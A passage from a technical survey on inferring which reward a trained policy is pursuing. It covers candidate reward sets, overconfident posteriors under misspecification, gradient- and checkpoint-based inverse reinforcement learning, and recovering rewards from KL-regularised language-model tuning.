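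None of the studies discussed so far ran the whole method in this way. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did not vary the learning algorithm, and Amado and colleagues' targets came from a planner, so they could not have misgeneralised. Brown and Young predicted the preferences of agents left out of the fit, but they took each agent's training history as given instead of inferring it.

Brown and Young's data are public, so a smaller test could be run without training any agents. It would fit latent policy gradients to three quarters of the agents, then rank all the possible pipelines using only the choices of the held-out agents. This would test the low-compute simulator but not the use of real comparison agents, because the data include only one agent per pipeline. Training a second agent for each of the 108 pipelines without distractors would make that test possible too.

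## When the true goal may be missing from the candidates

The posterior ranks only the rewards on the investigator's list. If the list held only mixtures of "keys" and "chests", one of them would still get the highest probability, even though no such mixture explains why the key-collecting agent chased the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

### How candidate sets are built

The simplest candidate set is a short list of named goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses four, one for each coloured balloon in a gridworld, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 elsewhere. Such goals are easy to understand and to train on, but a list of single objects leaves out goals such as avoiding a balloon or reaching two balloons in a certain order.

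A weighted sum of features can represent trade-offs, such as speed against safety. But each feature adds to the sum separately, so separate weights for coins and keys cannot represent a reward in which a coin is worth something only to an agent holding a key. The investigator can add a feature for that combination, but covering every combination of ten yes-or-no features takes 1,024 weights instead of ten, which is far too many for BOLFI.

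A neural reward function can represent almost any goal, so a good fit is almost no evidence that it has captured the target policy's true goal. For example, the function could give 1 for the action the target takes in each state and 0 for all others. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for a reward built this way from its own actions.

An investigator could also give a language model a description of the environment and some recordings, and ask it to write candidate rewards as code. This might turn up goals the investigator overlooked, though probably not ones that are hard to put into words, such as a preference for a certain pattern of pixels. The proposals may also overlap. If eight out of twenty are versions of "coin", weighting the proposals equally gives coins a prior probability of 40 per cent. Training ten seeds for each proposal would still take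 200 runs, despite the overlap.

A larger set of candidate rewards is less likely to omit the true goal, but it needs more training runs and contains more rewards that fit equally well. It usually makes sense to start with a small set and extend it if the best candidate fits badly.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

Suppose a target always goes to the nearest object. Each probe level has a coin and a gem in random places, and the list contains only "coin" and "gem". All the comparison agents trained on "coin" take the coin first in 90 per cent of levels, and all those trained on "gem" do so in 10 per cent. In 100 levels, the target takes the coin first 51 times and the gem 49 times. The odds are

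$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{gem}\mid D)} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{51-49} = 81,$$

so with equal priors "coin" has a posterior probability of 0.988. Yet a "coin" agent would take exactly 51 coins with a probability of only $5\times10^{-23}$. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one hides how badly both candidates fit.

If the investigator repeated this test with 100 new levels, one of the candidates would get a probability above 99 per cent about three times in four, and which one would be a matter of chance. More levels make the problem worse. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because Bayesian methods often give evolutionary trees suspiciously high probabilities. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 or 60 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior lies between 1 and 99 per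 cent in only 27 per cent of data sets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1 per cent. When they changed the 40 to 42, that hypothesis became the less wrong one, and its probability would approach 100 per cent with enough tosses. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis had a probability above 99 per cent in about 15 per cent of data sets.

This also happens in published research. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model gets almost all the probability even though other measures of fit show no large difference between the models.

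With a strict tolerance, rejection ABC can show the investigator that no candidate fits the target. In the example, the target's coin rate is 0.39 away from the "coin" agents' and 0.41 away from the "gem" agents'. At a tolerance of 0.10, no agent qualifies, so there is no posterior. If the investigator loosens the tolerance to 0.40 to get matches, every "coin" agent and no "gem" agent qualifies, so "coin" gets a probability of 1.

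*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when no parameter value can reproduce the data. As the data grow, ABC converges on the value whose average simulated summaries are closest to the observed ones. That value depends on the choice of summaries and discrepancy measure, and the posterior's uncertainty is generally unreliable. In the paper's worked example, a simple time-series model cannot match the data's variance. ABC still found the sensible parameter value, but a method that assumes normally distributed summaries gave a posterior with several peaks away from that value, and a neural method that estimates the likelihood ended up at the edge of the allowed range. Disagreement between methods is therefore a useful warning sign of misspecification.

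### Good predictions from the wrong reward

A wrong reward can also score best by predicting most actions correctly. Suppose a target policy waits beside a closed door for 99 steps, then steps through as it opens and takes a coin. A reward for standing by the door predicts 99 of the 100 actions. Agents trained on the coin reward also get the coin, but they wander while they wait and match only 60 of the target's actions, so the door reward fits much better by this measure.

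A large change in the inferred reward may hardly affect the accuracy of the predictions, especially when a long plan is rewarded only at the end. A small error in the model of how the agent behaves can then outweigh the few actions that reveal its goal. A probe in which the door is open from the start would expose the mistake, because the target would walk straight through. Comparing outcomes instead of single actions would also help.

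Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they value. Someone might keep smoking under every condition an experimenter could arrange, yet not value smoking. This is less of a problem for a trained policy if the question is only what it steers towards.

### Testing the best candidate's fit

An investigator should check whether the target differs from the winning candidate's agents by more than those agents, trained with different seeds, differ from one another. If the "coin" agents differ from one another by 0.05 on average and the target differs from them by 0.39, "coin" is a poor explanation however high its posterior is. If the ranking test described earlier rejects the target for every candidate, either the candidate list or the comparison training is probably wrong.

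Testing many outcomes separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5 per cent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. To address this, *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) combines 300 tests for local distortions and three overall tests into one p-value. A simpler method is to find each policy's most unusual result across all the probes, then rank the target policy's result against those of the comparison agents.

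Kelly and colleagues also describe checking how the share of accepted simulations falls as the tolerance shrinks, since an irregular decline can indicate that the model is wrong. In the coin and gem example, every "coin" agent is accepted at a tolerance of 0.40 and none at 0.35, and both tolerances are far larger than the differences between seeds.

The other main check is to predict behaviour in probe environments not used in the fit. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general version, a posterior predictive check, in which one draws parameters from the posterior, simulates data from each, and sees whether the real observation looks typical. Here the investigator could place the gem near the start and the coin far away. The "coin" agents would still mostly go to the coin, but the target would take the gem every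 time. If the target took the coin when the positions were reversed, that would suggest the missing candidate, "nearest object". Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it, as it was in the menu studies.

### "None of these" and a cloned policy

The investigator can add "none of these" to the candidates, but that option needs a likelihood. One choice is to treat every coin count from 0 to 100 as equally likely, which gives each a probability of about 0.01. Suppose "none of these" has a prior of 10 per cent and the two named goals have 45 per cent each.

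| Coins taken first in 100 levels | "Coin" | "Gem" | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 88 | 98% | under 0.01% | 2% |

This works well for a single outcome. With twenty outcomes, "none of these" spreads its probability evenly over so many combinations that a bad candidate could score higher. The option also doesn't suggest what the missing goal is, but it lets the investigator leave the question open. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that rejecting a hypothesis that might be true is much more harmful than failing to reject a false one, so underconfident posteriors are preferable to overconfident ones.

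A cloned policy is a more demanding baseline. The investigator trains a network to copy the target's recorded actions, without any reward, and compares its predictions with those of the best candidate's agents. The comparison is most useful in new levels, because the clone has already seen the target act in the familiar ones and should predict better there. If the clone's accuracy falls from 97 per cent in familiar levels to 60 in new ones while the "coin" agents stay at about 85, the goal explains something that copying missed. If the clone does at least as well as the agents in new levels, assuming a goal has not improved the predictions. The result depends partly on how well the clone's network generalises, so it is worth trying more than one network.

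### Policies without a single goal

The target may have no goal that a reward function would usefully describe. It may follow habits, or pursue different goals in different situations. Orseau and colleagues test for this with a comparison like the one in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. The probability that a trajectory $\tau$ comes from an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau)+M_d(\tau)}.$$

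Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the actions over the candidate goals, allowing for occasional mistakes. $M_d$ is the average over "devices", which choose each move by a fixed rule based on their last move and the kind of square in front of them. The two explanations have equal priors.

An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was judged over 200 million times as likely to be a device as an agent. One that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. But one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because an object following a simple rule would have been unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

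Another trajectory headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents had to keep a single goal, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. An investigator who considers only fixed goals could therefore mistake an agent that changes its goal for a system that has none. The conclusion about the wall-follower also depends on the candidate goals, because none of the four was "stay away from walls".

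If a policy's goal depends on the situation, the candidates can include rules such as "cheese if it is within five squares, otherwise the corner". Each rule should distinguish only a few situations, because a rule with a separate goal for every state would fit any policy and predict nothing about new states.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat having a goal as a matter of degree. They measure how much better than chance one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it optimises a utility function $U$ (in effect, a reward):

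$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

In a Markov decision process, $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum-entropy policy for $U$ at skill level $\beta$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. For example, if a mouse must go left or right to find cheese and goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from short and long episodes aren't directly comparable.

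When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of functions. Broadening the class can raise this score but never lower it. If the class includes rewards for taking exactly the actions the target policy takes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that in their framework every system acts optimally for some combination of a goal and beliefs about its environment. The combination may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. Being able to describe a policy in terms of a goal is therefore no evidence that the description is useful. The description is better justified if a goal from a limited list, fixed in advance, predicts new behaviour better than a habit or a clone does.

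### Missing reward or simulator error

A poor fit may mean that the true reward is missing from the candidates or that the comparison agents learned differently from the target, and posterior predictive checks can't distinguish between these explanations.

Simulators in other fields have the same problem. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) points out that realistic simulators are always wrong to some degree. Some recent methods can correct for this when the error distorts the data but leaves the parameters' meaning intact, an assumption made in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025). That paper warns that the size of the gap between simulated and real data does not by itself show whether a correction is possible. *MA-SBI* (2026) uses text about the context to correct for fixed shifts in a simulator's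 output, and came close to the ideal result on four of five benchmarks. Knowing that a target sees a blurrier image than the comparison agents might help in a similar way. A missing goal is harder to correct for, because no candidate has the right meaning. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that none of the methods it covers fully solves the problem of structural errors in a simulator.

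In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) infer which parameter brings the model closest to the truth, with guarantees that hold even if the model is wrong. They separately test whether the model fits. An investigator could likewise report "coin" as the closest candidate without claiming that it is the target's goal.

A control experiment can separate the two causes. The target's developers use the target's own pipeline to train a few control policies on each candidate reward, and the investigator runs these policies in the same probes. The investigator would use such policies as the comparison agents if training them took fewer resources. The table gives three invented results for "coin", with average distances in coin rate.

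| Controls from comparison agents | Target from comparison agents | Target from controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.39 | the reward is not "coin" |
| 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.05 | simulator error |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 | possibly both |

If the target is far from the controls for every candidate, the target's training reward is probably missing from the list. The second row concerns only the training reward, not the goal a policy learned. The target and the controls may all have been trained on "coin" but learned to take the nearest object, in which case "nearest object" is still missing from the list of current goals.

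Without the developers' help, the investigator can retrain the "coin" agents with other networks and inputs, and separately train agents on new rewards with the original settings. If only one of these changes makes the agents match the target in fresh probes, it is the more likely explanation for the earlier mismatch. If both do, the cause remains unclear.

### Averaging over every reward that fits

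In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) average all the rewards within certain bounds that are consistent with an expert's behaviour, instead of choosing one candidate. They aim to decide how to act in a new environment when nothing else is known about the expert's reward.

For an expert that always takes an optimal action, every reward that fits has the form

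$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+A(s,a),$$

where $A$ is zero for the expert's action and zero or negative for any other. The bounds allow $V$ to be positive or negative equally, so its terms cancel in the average. What remains is the same penalty for every action the expert did not take. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for copying the expert in a state it visited and 0 for doing anything else there.

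An agent that plans with this reward therefore tries to repeat the expert's actions. In Lazzati and Metelli's ten-by-ten gridworlds, it did so even when they reversed the effect of the arrow keys. For the CoinRun agent that runs past coins, the average would reward pressing "right" in familiar states, and the explanation would include neither the coin nor the wall. The average does not help identify a goal, but it could serve as another benchmark alongside the clone. So far it works only in environments small enough to list every state.

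Their analysis of priors applies more widely. They show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. Suppose the left-hand path leads to one object and the right-hand path leads to a room with three, all equally far away. If the objects' values are independent and identically distributed, the best object is on the right three times in four, so the prior favours going right before anyone has observed the target. An investigator can check for this bias by first running the comparison agents in the probes and counting how often each behaviour occurs, weighting each agent by its reward's prior probability.

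## Using training gradients instead of whole runs

Training comparison agents takes most of the method's compute. An investigator who has the target's weights can sometimes skip this step, because a policy that has finished training on a reward should hardly change with further training on that reward, while most other rewards would change it more. The investigator can therefore calculate how each candidate reward would move the target's weights and prefer the candidates that would barely move them.

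### The zero-gradient condition

Let $\theta$ be the target policy's weights and $J(\theta,R)$ its expected return under reward $R$. The policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ gives the rate at which the return rises as each weight increases, and many reinforcement-learning algorithms train by repeatedly taking small steps in this direction. If the policy is optimal for $R$, no small step raises the return, so the gradient is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) uses this fact to infer a reward without training any agents.

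The calculation is simplest for rewards that are weighted sums of features, $R_\omega=\sum_i \omega_i\phi_i$. If $\psi_i(\theta)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $i$, then

$$J(\theta,R_\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i\psi_i(\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_i \omega_i\nabla_\theta\psi_i = G\omega.$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $G$ is the gradient for feature $i$ alone. The investigator can estimate it from recordings of the target, using

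$$\nabla_\theta\psi_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t,a_t)\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l)\right],$$

which credits each occurrence of a feature to the actions that came before it. The same $G$ serves for every candidate, so testing another one takes a single matrix multiplication. To search all possible weightings, the investigator solves

$$\min_\omega \lVert G\omega\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad \omega_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\omega_i=1.$$

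Without the constraints, $\omega=0$ would always win, since a reward of zero everywhere has zero gradient.

As an example, suppose a policy has two weights and collects coins and gems. Raising the first weight slightly gains coins at a rate of 2 and loses gems at a rate of 4. Raising the second loses coins at a rate of 1 and gains gems at a rate of 2. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&-4\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

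and $G\omega=0$ gives $\omega=(2/3,\,1/3)$. The policy has no reason to change if a coin is worth twice as much as a gem. Now add keys, with a gradient of $(-2,1)$. The weights $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ also give zero, so the test cannot tell whether the policy is trading coins against gems or against keys. Pirotta and Restelli's error bound reflects this problem. When the features' gradients lie nearly along one line, even a small measurement error can change the inferred weights completely.

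Reversing the sign of a reward reverses the direction of its gradient but not its length, so the test gives "seek coins" and "avoid coins" identical scores. Requiring positive weights avoids this ambiguity only if the investigator already knows which features are desirable. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli) first finds the rewards that make the gradient zero, then chooses the one that most penalises departures from the observed policy. This second step can separate the two coin rewards, because small changes to a coin-seeking policy lower its return under "seek coins" and raise it under "avoid coins".

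An object that the target never touches causes a different error. Its column in the estimated $G$ is all zeros, so a target that runs past every coin appears perfectly adapted to the coin reward. Pirotta and Restelli remove such features and constant features beforehand and give them zero weight. Zero weight is correct if the target ignores coins, but wrong if it wants coins and cannot reach them.

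Reward shaping does not affect the exact gradient, so the test automatically treats shaped versions of a reward as one candidate.

### Measuring the gradient

Pirotta and Restelli first tested their method on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which an agent steers a system towards a resting point without using too much effort. They drew random reward weights for versions of the problem with 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. When they knew the expert's policy, the errors shrank as they added recordings. For the five-dimensional version with 1,000 episodes, solving for the weights directly took about 1.7 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took between four minutes and an hour, depending on how it estimated the gradient.

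The estimator also affected accuracy. In two dimensions, estimators that subtracted a baseline from the returns to reduce noise had smaller errors with 10 episodes than the plain estimators had with 1,000. When Pirotta and Restelli had only recordings of the expert, they trained a policy to imitate the expert and used that policy's gradient. This usually worked, but with one type of imitation policy, one estimator did not improve even after 1,000 episodes.

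They also used the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They inferred a reward with 49 features, trained a new policy on it, and counted the steps the policy needed. Their method beat the four alternatives when there were very few recordings but ranked in the middle when there were more. The inferred rewards favoured approaching the goal slowly, but the true reward did not.

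A gradient estimate is never exactly zero, so the investigator needs to know how large an estimate noise alone could produce. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, treat the estimated matrix $\hat G$ as the true matrix plus normally distributed noise. For each $\omega$, their method, Σ-GIRL, finds the most likely true matrix that would make the gradient zero. This amounts to minimising

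$$S(\omega)=(\hat G\omega)^{\top}C_\omega^{-1}(\hat G\omega),$$

where $C_\omega$ is the covariance of the estimated gradient $\hat G\omega$. With one policy weight, $S$ is simply the squared number of standard errors between the gradient and zero.

An investigator can also use $\exp(-S/2)$ as the likelihood of a candidate. Suppose candidate A has a gradient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005, and candidate B has a gradient of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The plain test ranks A higher because its gradient is smaller. But A's gradient is four standard errors from zero and B's is only one, so the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favour of B. B's advantage comes partly from the imprecise measurement of its gradient, and more recordings could reverse the result.

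In a two-dimensional control problem, Σ-GIRL recovered the reward weights more accurately than Pirotta and Restelli's method. The researchers had deliberately made the agent's actions much noisier in one direction than the other, and modelling the noise helps most in that situation. In a continuous gridworld, 30 episodes were enough to recover the weights almost exactly.

In another of their experiments, two agents shared a reward that penalised puddles, but one always walked around them by the upper route and the other by the lower. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from the first agent alone, but it could from both together. A developer with several policies trained on the same unknown reward should therefore analyse them together. Σ-GIRL took about 1.5 seconds or less in this setting, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for a method that repeatedly solves for the best policy. The researchers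 also sorted 14 Twitter accounts into three groups by what they seemed to want from retweeting, but nobody knows those users' true rewards.

Noise is harder to handle in a large network. Brown and Young's maze agents had 4.8 million weights, so with ten reward features the full covariance matrix would have over two quadrillion entries. Instead, one can estimate the gradient from two separate batches of episodes and take the dot product of the two estimates. On average, this equals the squared length of the true gradient because the independent errors cancel, whereas the squared length of a single estimate is too large on average.

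### One state and two actions

The zero-gradient test can return an empty answer if the investigator leaves out part of the training objective. Suppose a policy has one state and two actions, which pay $r_1$ and $r_2$. It has a single weight $\theta$ and takes action 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The target takes action 1 with probability 0.8. Its expected return is $pr_1+(1-p)r_2$, so the gradient is

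$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)=0.16\,(r_1-r_2).$$

This is zero only if the two actions have the same reward. The test therefore indicates that the target has no preference, although it chooses action 1 four times as often as action 2.

Many training programs add an entropy bonus for varied choices. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\left[r_1-r_2-\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right],$$

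which is zero when

$$r_1-r_2=\tau\ln 4\approx1.39\,\tau.$$

The target now prefers action 1, and the bonus explains why it still takes action 2 a fifth of the time. If the investigator assumes twice the true $\tau$, the inferred difference doubles but keeps its sign. If the investigator leaves out the bonus, they no longer recover the preference. The investigator should therefore differentiate the objective that the training program used, including any penalties. For language models trained with a penalty for moving away from a starting model, the same reasoning gives a closed-form expression for the reward.

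The target might also be at 0.8 because its training stopped early. Suppose it had no entropy bonus, started at $p=0.5$, and used a learning rate of 0.1. It would reach 0.8 after about 65 steps if the reward for action 1 were 1 higher than for action 2, or after about 650 steps if it were 0.1 higher. The gradient under either reward is still positive at that point, so the test wrongly ranks equal rewards above both. Even with the right objective, the test assumes that training has finished.

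At the other extreme, a saturated policy passes the test for almost any reward. If the target takes action 1 with probability 0.999, then $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, and a reward difference of 1 produces a gradient 160 times smaller than it did at 0.8. A difference of −1, which favours the other action, produces an equally small gradient and so passes equally well. The natural gradient, which adjusts for how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities, divides out the factor $p(1-p)$. But estimating it still requires examples of action 2, which the target takes once in a thousand choices.

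Pirotta and Restelli warn that their result is reliable only if the smallest gradient is below a threshold that depends on the problem. If the gradient is too large, the optimal policy for the inferred reward may be nothing like the target.

### Inferring a reward from checkpoints

Checkpoints from the target's training avoid some of these problems, because the investigator can use the direction in which the policy moved. If the weights changed by $\Delta_t$ between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$, and the learning rate was $\alpha_t$, then plain gradient training implies $\Delta_t=\alpha_tG_t\omega$. LOGEL, the method that Ramponi and colleagues developed for checkpoints, finds the reward weights by least squares:

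$$\min_\omega\sum_t\lVert\Delta_t-\alpha_tG_t\omega\rVert^2.$$

In the one-state example without a bonus, the gradient at $p=0.5$ is $0.25(r_1-r_2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $r_1-r_2$ must be 1 if the policy weight rises by 0.025, and $-1$ if it falls by 0.025. We can therefore tell the sign of the reward from checkpoints, which the zero-gradient test does not identify. Checkpoints give no information once training has converged, because the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

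LOGEL can also estimate unknown learning rates and, if the investigator has only recordings from each stage, reconstruct the policies by imitation. In a gridworld with five kinds of terrain, one training step was enough to recover the reward when the gradient estimate was accurate, but LOGEL needed several steps when it had only five short episodes per step. LOGEL also worked when the observed agent learned by Q-learning, which does not follow the policy gradient.

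Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, had earlier assumed larger updates. In their model, the learner calculates the value of each action under its current policy $\pi_1$, including an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, and then switches to the policy $\pi_2$ that is best for those values. They proved that one such update reveals the reward up to shaping:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\Vert\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s'))\big].$$

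If the two policies are identical, the second term disappears and the reward is $\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. For the one-state target, this again gives a difference of $\alpha\ln4$.

Jacq and colleagues first gave an observer exact knowledge of a learner's two successive policies in a gridworld. The observer recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible score, although the learner's second policy had scored only 0.72. The researchers then gave the observer 1,000 recorded state-action pairs per update and tried other kinds of learner. The observer assumed an entropy weight of 0.7, but the two soft learners and the scoring used 0.3.

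| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | New agent trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement, as assumed | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of uniform and optimal policies | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method still worked with the wrong entropy weight and, in most cases, with the wrong learning algorithm. In tests with simulated robots, the new agents beat the learner's last observed policy in three of four tasks. In the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the new agent did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the learner fell over so often in early training that lying on the ground looked rewarding. LOGEL later found a good reward for the hopping robot, but it only had to set the weights of two suitable features, forward movement and effort, while Jacq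 and colleagues' method had to learn a neural reward function.

These scores show that the inferred rewards are useful for training, but not that they are correct. The learners had stopped early, so it was possible to outperform them, and the robot agents started from a copy of the learner's last policy. Under those conditions, a reward that only slightly improves on good imitation could score well.

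How much an observer can infer also depends on what they know about the learning algorithm. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from the agent's actions alone. They first assume that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find actions that do nearly as well as the best one, but no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. For example, an agent that soon settles on coins might value gems at nine tenths of a coin or at nothing.

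The guarantees are stronger if the learner's choices converge to the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$, because an observer who fixes the total of the rewards can then infer their sizes from how often the learner makes each choice. This supports using the training code when it is available, since an observer who knows only that a policy improved can infer little about the size of its preferences.

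*Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends Jacq and colleagues' approach to several agents that learn at the same time, without assuming they have reached an equilibrium. Developers might need this if the target trained against other learning agents, because each agent's improvement changes the environment for the rest.

### Training the target a little further

An investigator who has the weights and the training program can also let the program apply the gradients. The investigator makes several copies of the target, trains each one briefly on a candidate reward, and measures how much its behaviour changes. Every copy starts with the target's habits, so those habits do not add to the discrepancy, whereas they would if the comparison agents were trained from scratch.

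The further training should use the target's final learning rate and optimiser settings, because restarting with a high learning rate could change even a fully trained policy. If the algorithm uses a critic, the investigator should first train a new critic on the candidate reward while the policy stays frozen. Otherwise, the old critic's estimates could push the policy in the wrong direction.

Random updates will still move the copies somewhat. Averaging over seeds mostly cancels this drift and leaves the shift that the reward causes. In an invented CoinRun test with displaced coins, the target takes the coin in 20 per cent of levels. After 2 per cent of a full training run, ten copies trained on the coin reward take it in 65 per cent of levels on average, and ten trained on the right-hand-end reward take it in 18 per cent. If copies trained on the same reward vary by 5 percentage points,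 the standard error of each average is about 1.6, so chance could easily explain the fall from 20 to 18 but not the rise to 65. The target's current behaviour therefore fits the right-hand-end reward much better.

Ten candidates with ten seeds each would need 100 of these short runs, which together take as much compute as two full runs, plus the compute to train the critics. Training 100 comparison agents from scratch would take 100 full runs. An outsider who has only recordings of the target cannot do the short runs on the target itself. Using an imitation of the target is a poor substitute, because a network of a different design may have room to improve where the target had none.

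As with comparison agents, the choice of levels determines what the investigator can infer. In levels with displaced coins, a target that learned to run right will change quickly when trained on the coin reward, even if it was originally trained on that reward, so the result is evidence about what the target pursues now rather than what it was trained on. In the original levels, the reward for reaching the coin and the reward for reaching the right-hand end agree in every state the target visits, so they produce the same updates.

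A lack of change can be misleading too. If the copies never find the coin, they receive no reward for it and their behaviour may stay the same, like that of the agent in the corridor of fifty squares. As a control, the investigator can train an agent known to ignore coins on the coin reward for the same number of steps and check that its behaviour changes. The control also gives a scale for comparing candidates, since some rewards are harder to learn than others, and with plain gradient training, doubling a reward doubles the size of each update.

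If the target policy's training was unfinished, further training on the correct reward will keep changing the policy. The investigator can compare the change each candidate reward produces with the changes across the target's last few checkpoints. A candidate that continues the earlier trend is more plausible than one that leaves the policy unchanged, because a policy that was still improving should keep improving when training resumes.

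Flat regions and saturated policies can make the shift small for any candidate, so a large shift is stronger evidence against a candidate than a small shift is for it. If the target has clearly finished training, the investigator could use short runs to discard most of a long candidate list, then train full comparison agents on the few that remain. None of the gradient-based inference papers described here tested this procedure or included a target that had learned a goal other than its training reward. The gridworld cheese agents would be a suitable first test, since some learned to seek the cheese and others the corner.

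## Fine-tuned language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the preceding text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then usually train it on examples of good replies, and finally tune it by reinforcement learning on a reward for whole replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people prefer. To infer the reward from the tuned model, an investigator can treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action.

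The main difficulty is the compute needed for training. Training a maze agent can take under an hour, but few investigators have enough compute to tune a large language model ten times for every candidate reward. Text is also harder to compare than routes through a maze, since two replies can mean the same thing but share hardly any words. One advantage is that investigators often have the model from before tuning and can compare it with the tuned model to see what changed, whereas a maze agent's random initial weights contain no information about its goal.

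### The reward as a log-probability ratio

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the tuned model close to the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Tuning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the solution. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, and setting the derivative for each reply to zero, gives

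$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0.$$

The best policy is therefore the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Taking logarithms turns this into a formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

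The last term depends only on the prompt. Suppose someone asks a model whether their essay is good, and the model has three possible replies. With $\beta=0.5$, tuning to the optimum gives these results:

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Tuned probability | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.30 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.48 |
| Criticism | 0.60 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.52 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.013 | −1.02 |

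Adding $\beta\log Z=0.52$ to the last column recovers the rewards. An investigator doesn't know $Z$, but can still tell that praise earned 1 more than criticism and criticism earned 0.5 more than refusal. The investigator can't use the formula to compare replies to different prompts, because each prompt has its own $Z$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the rewards is too.

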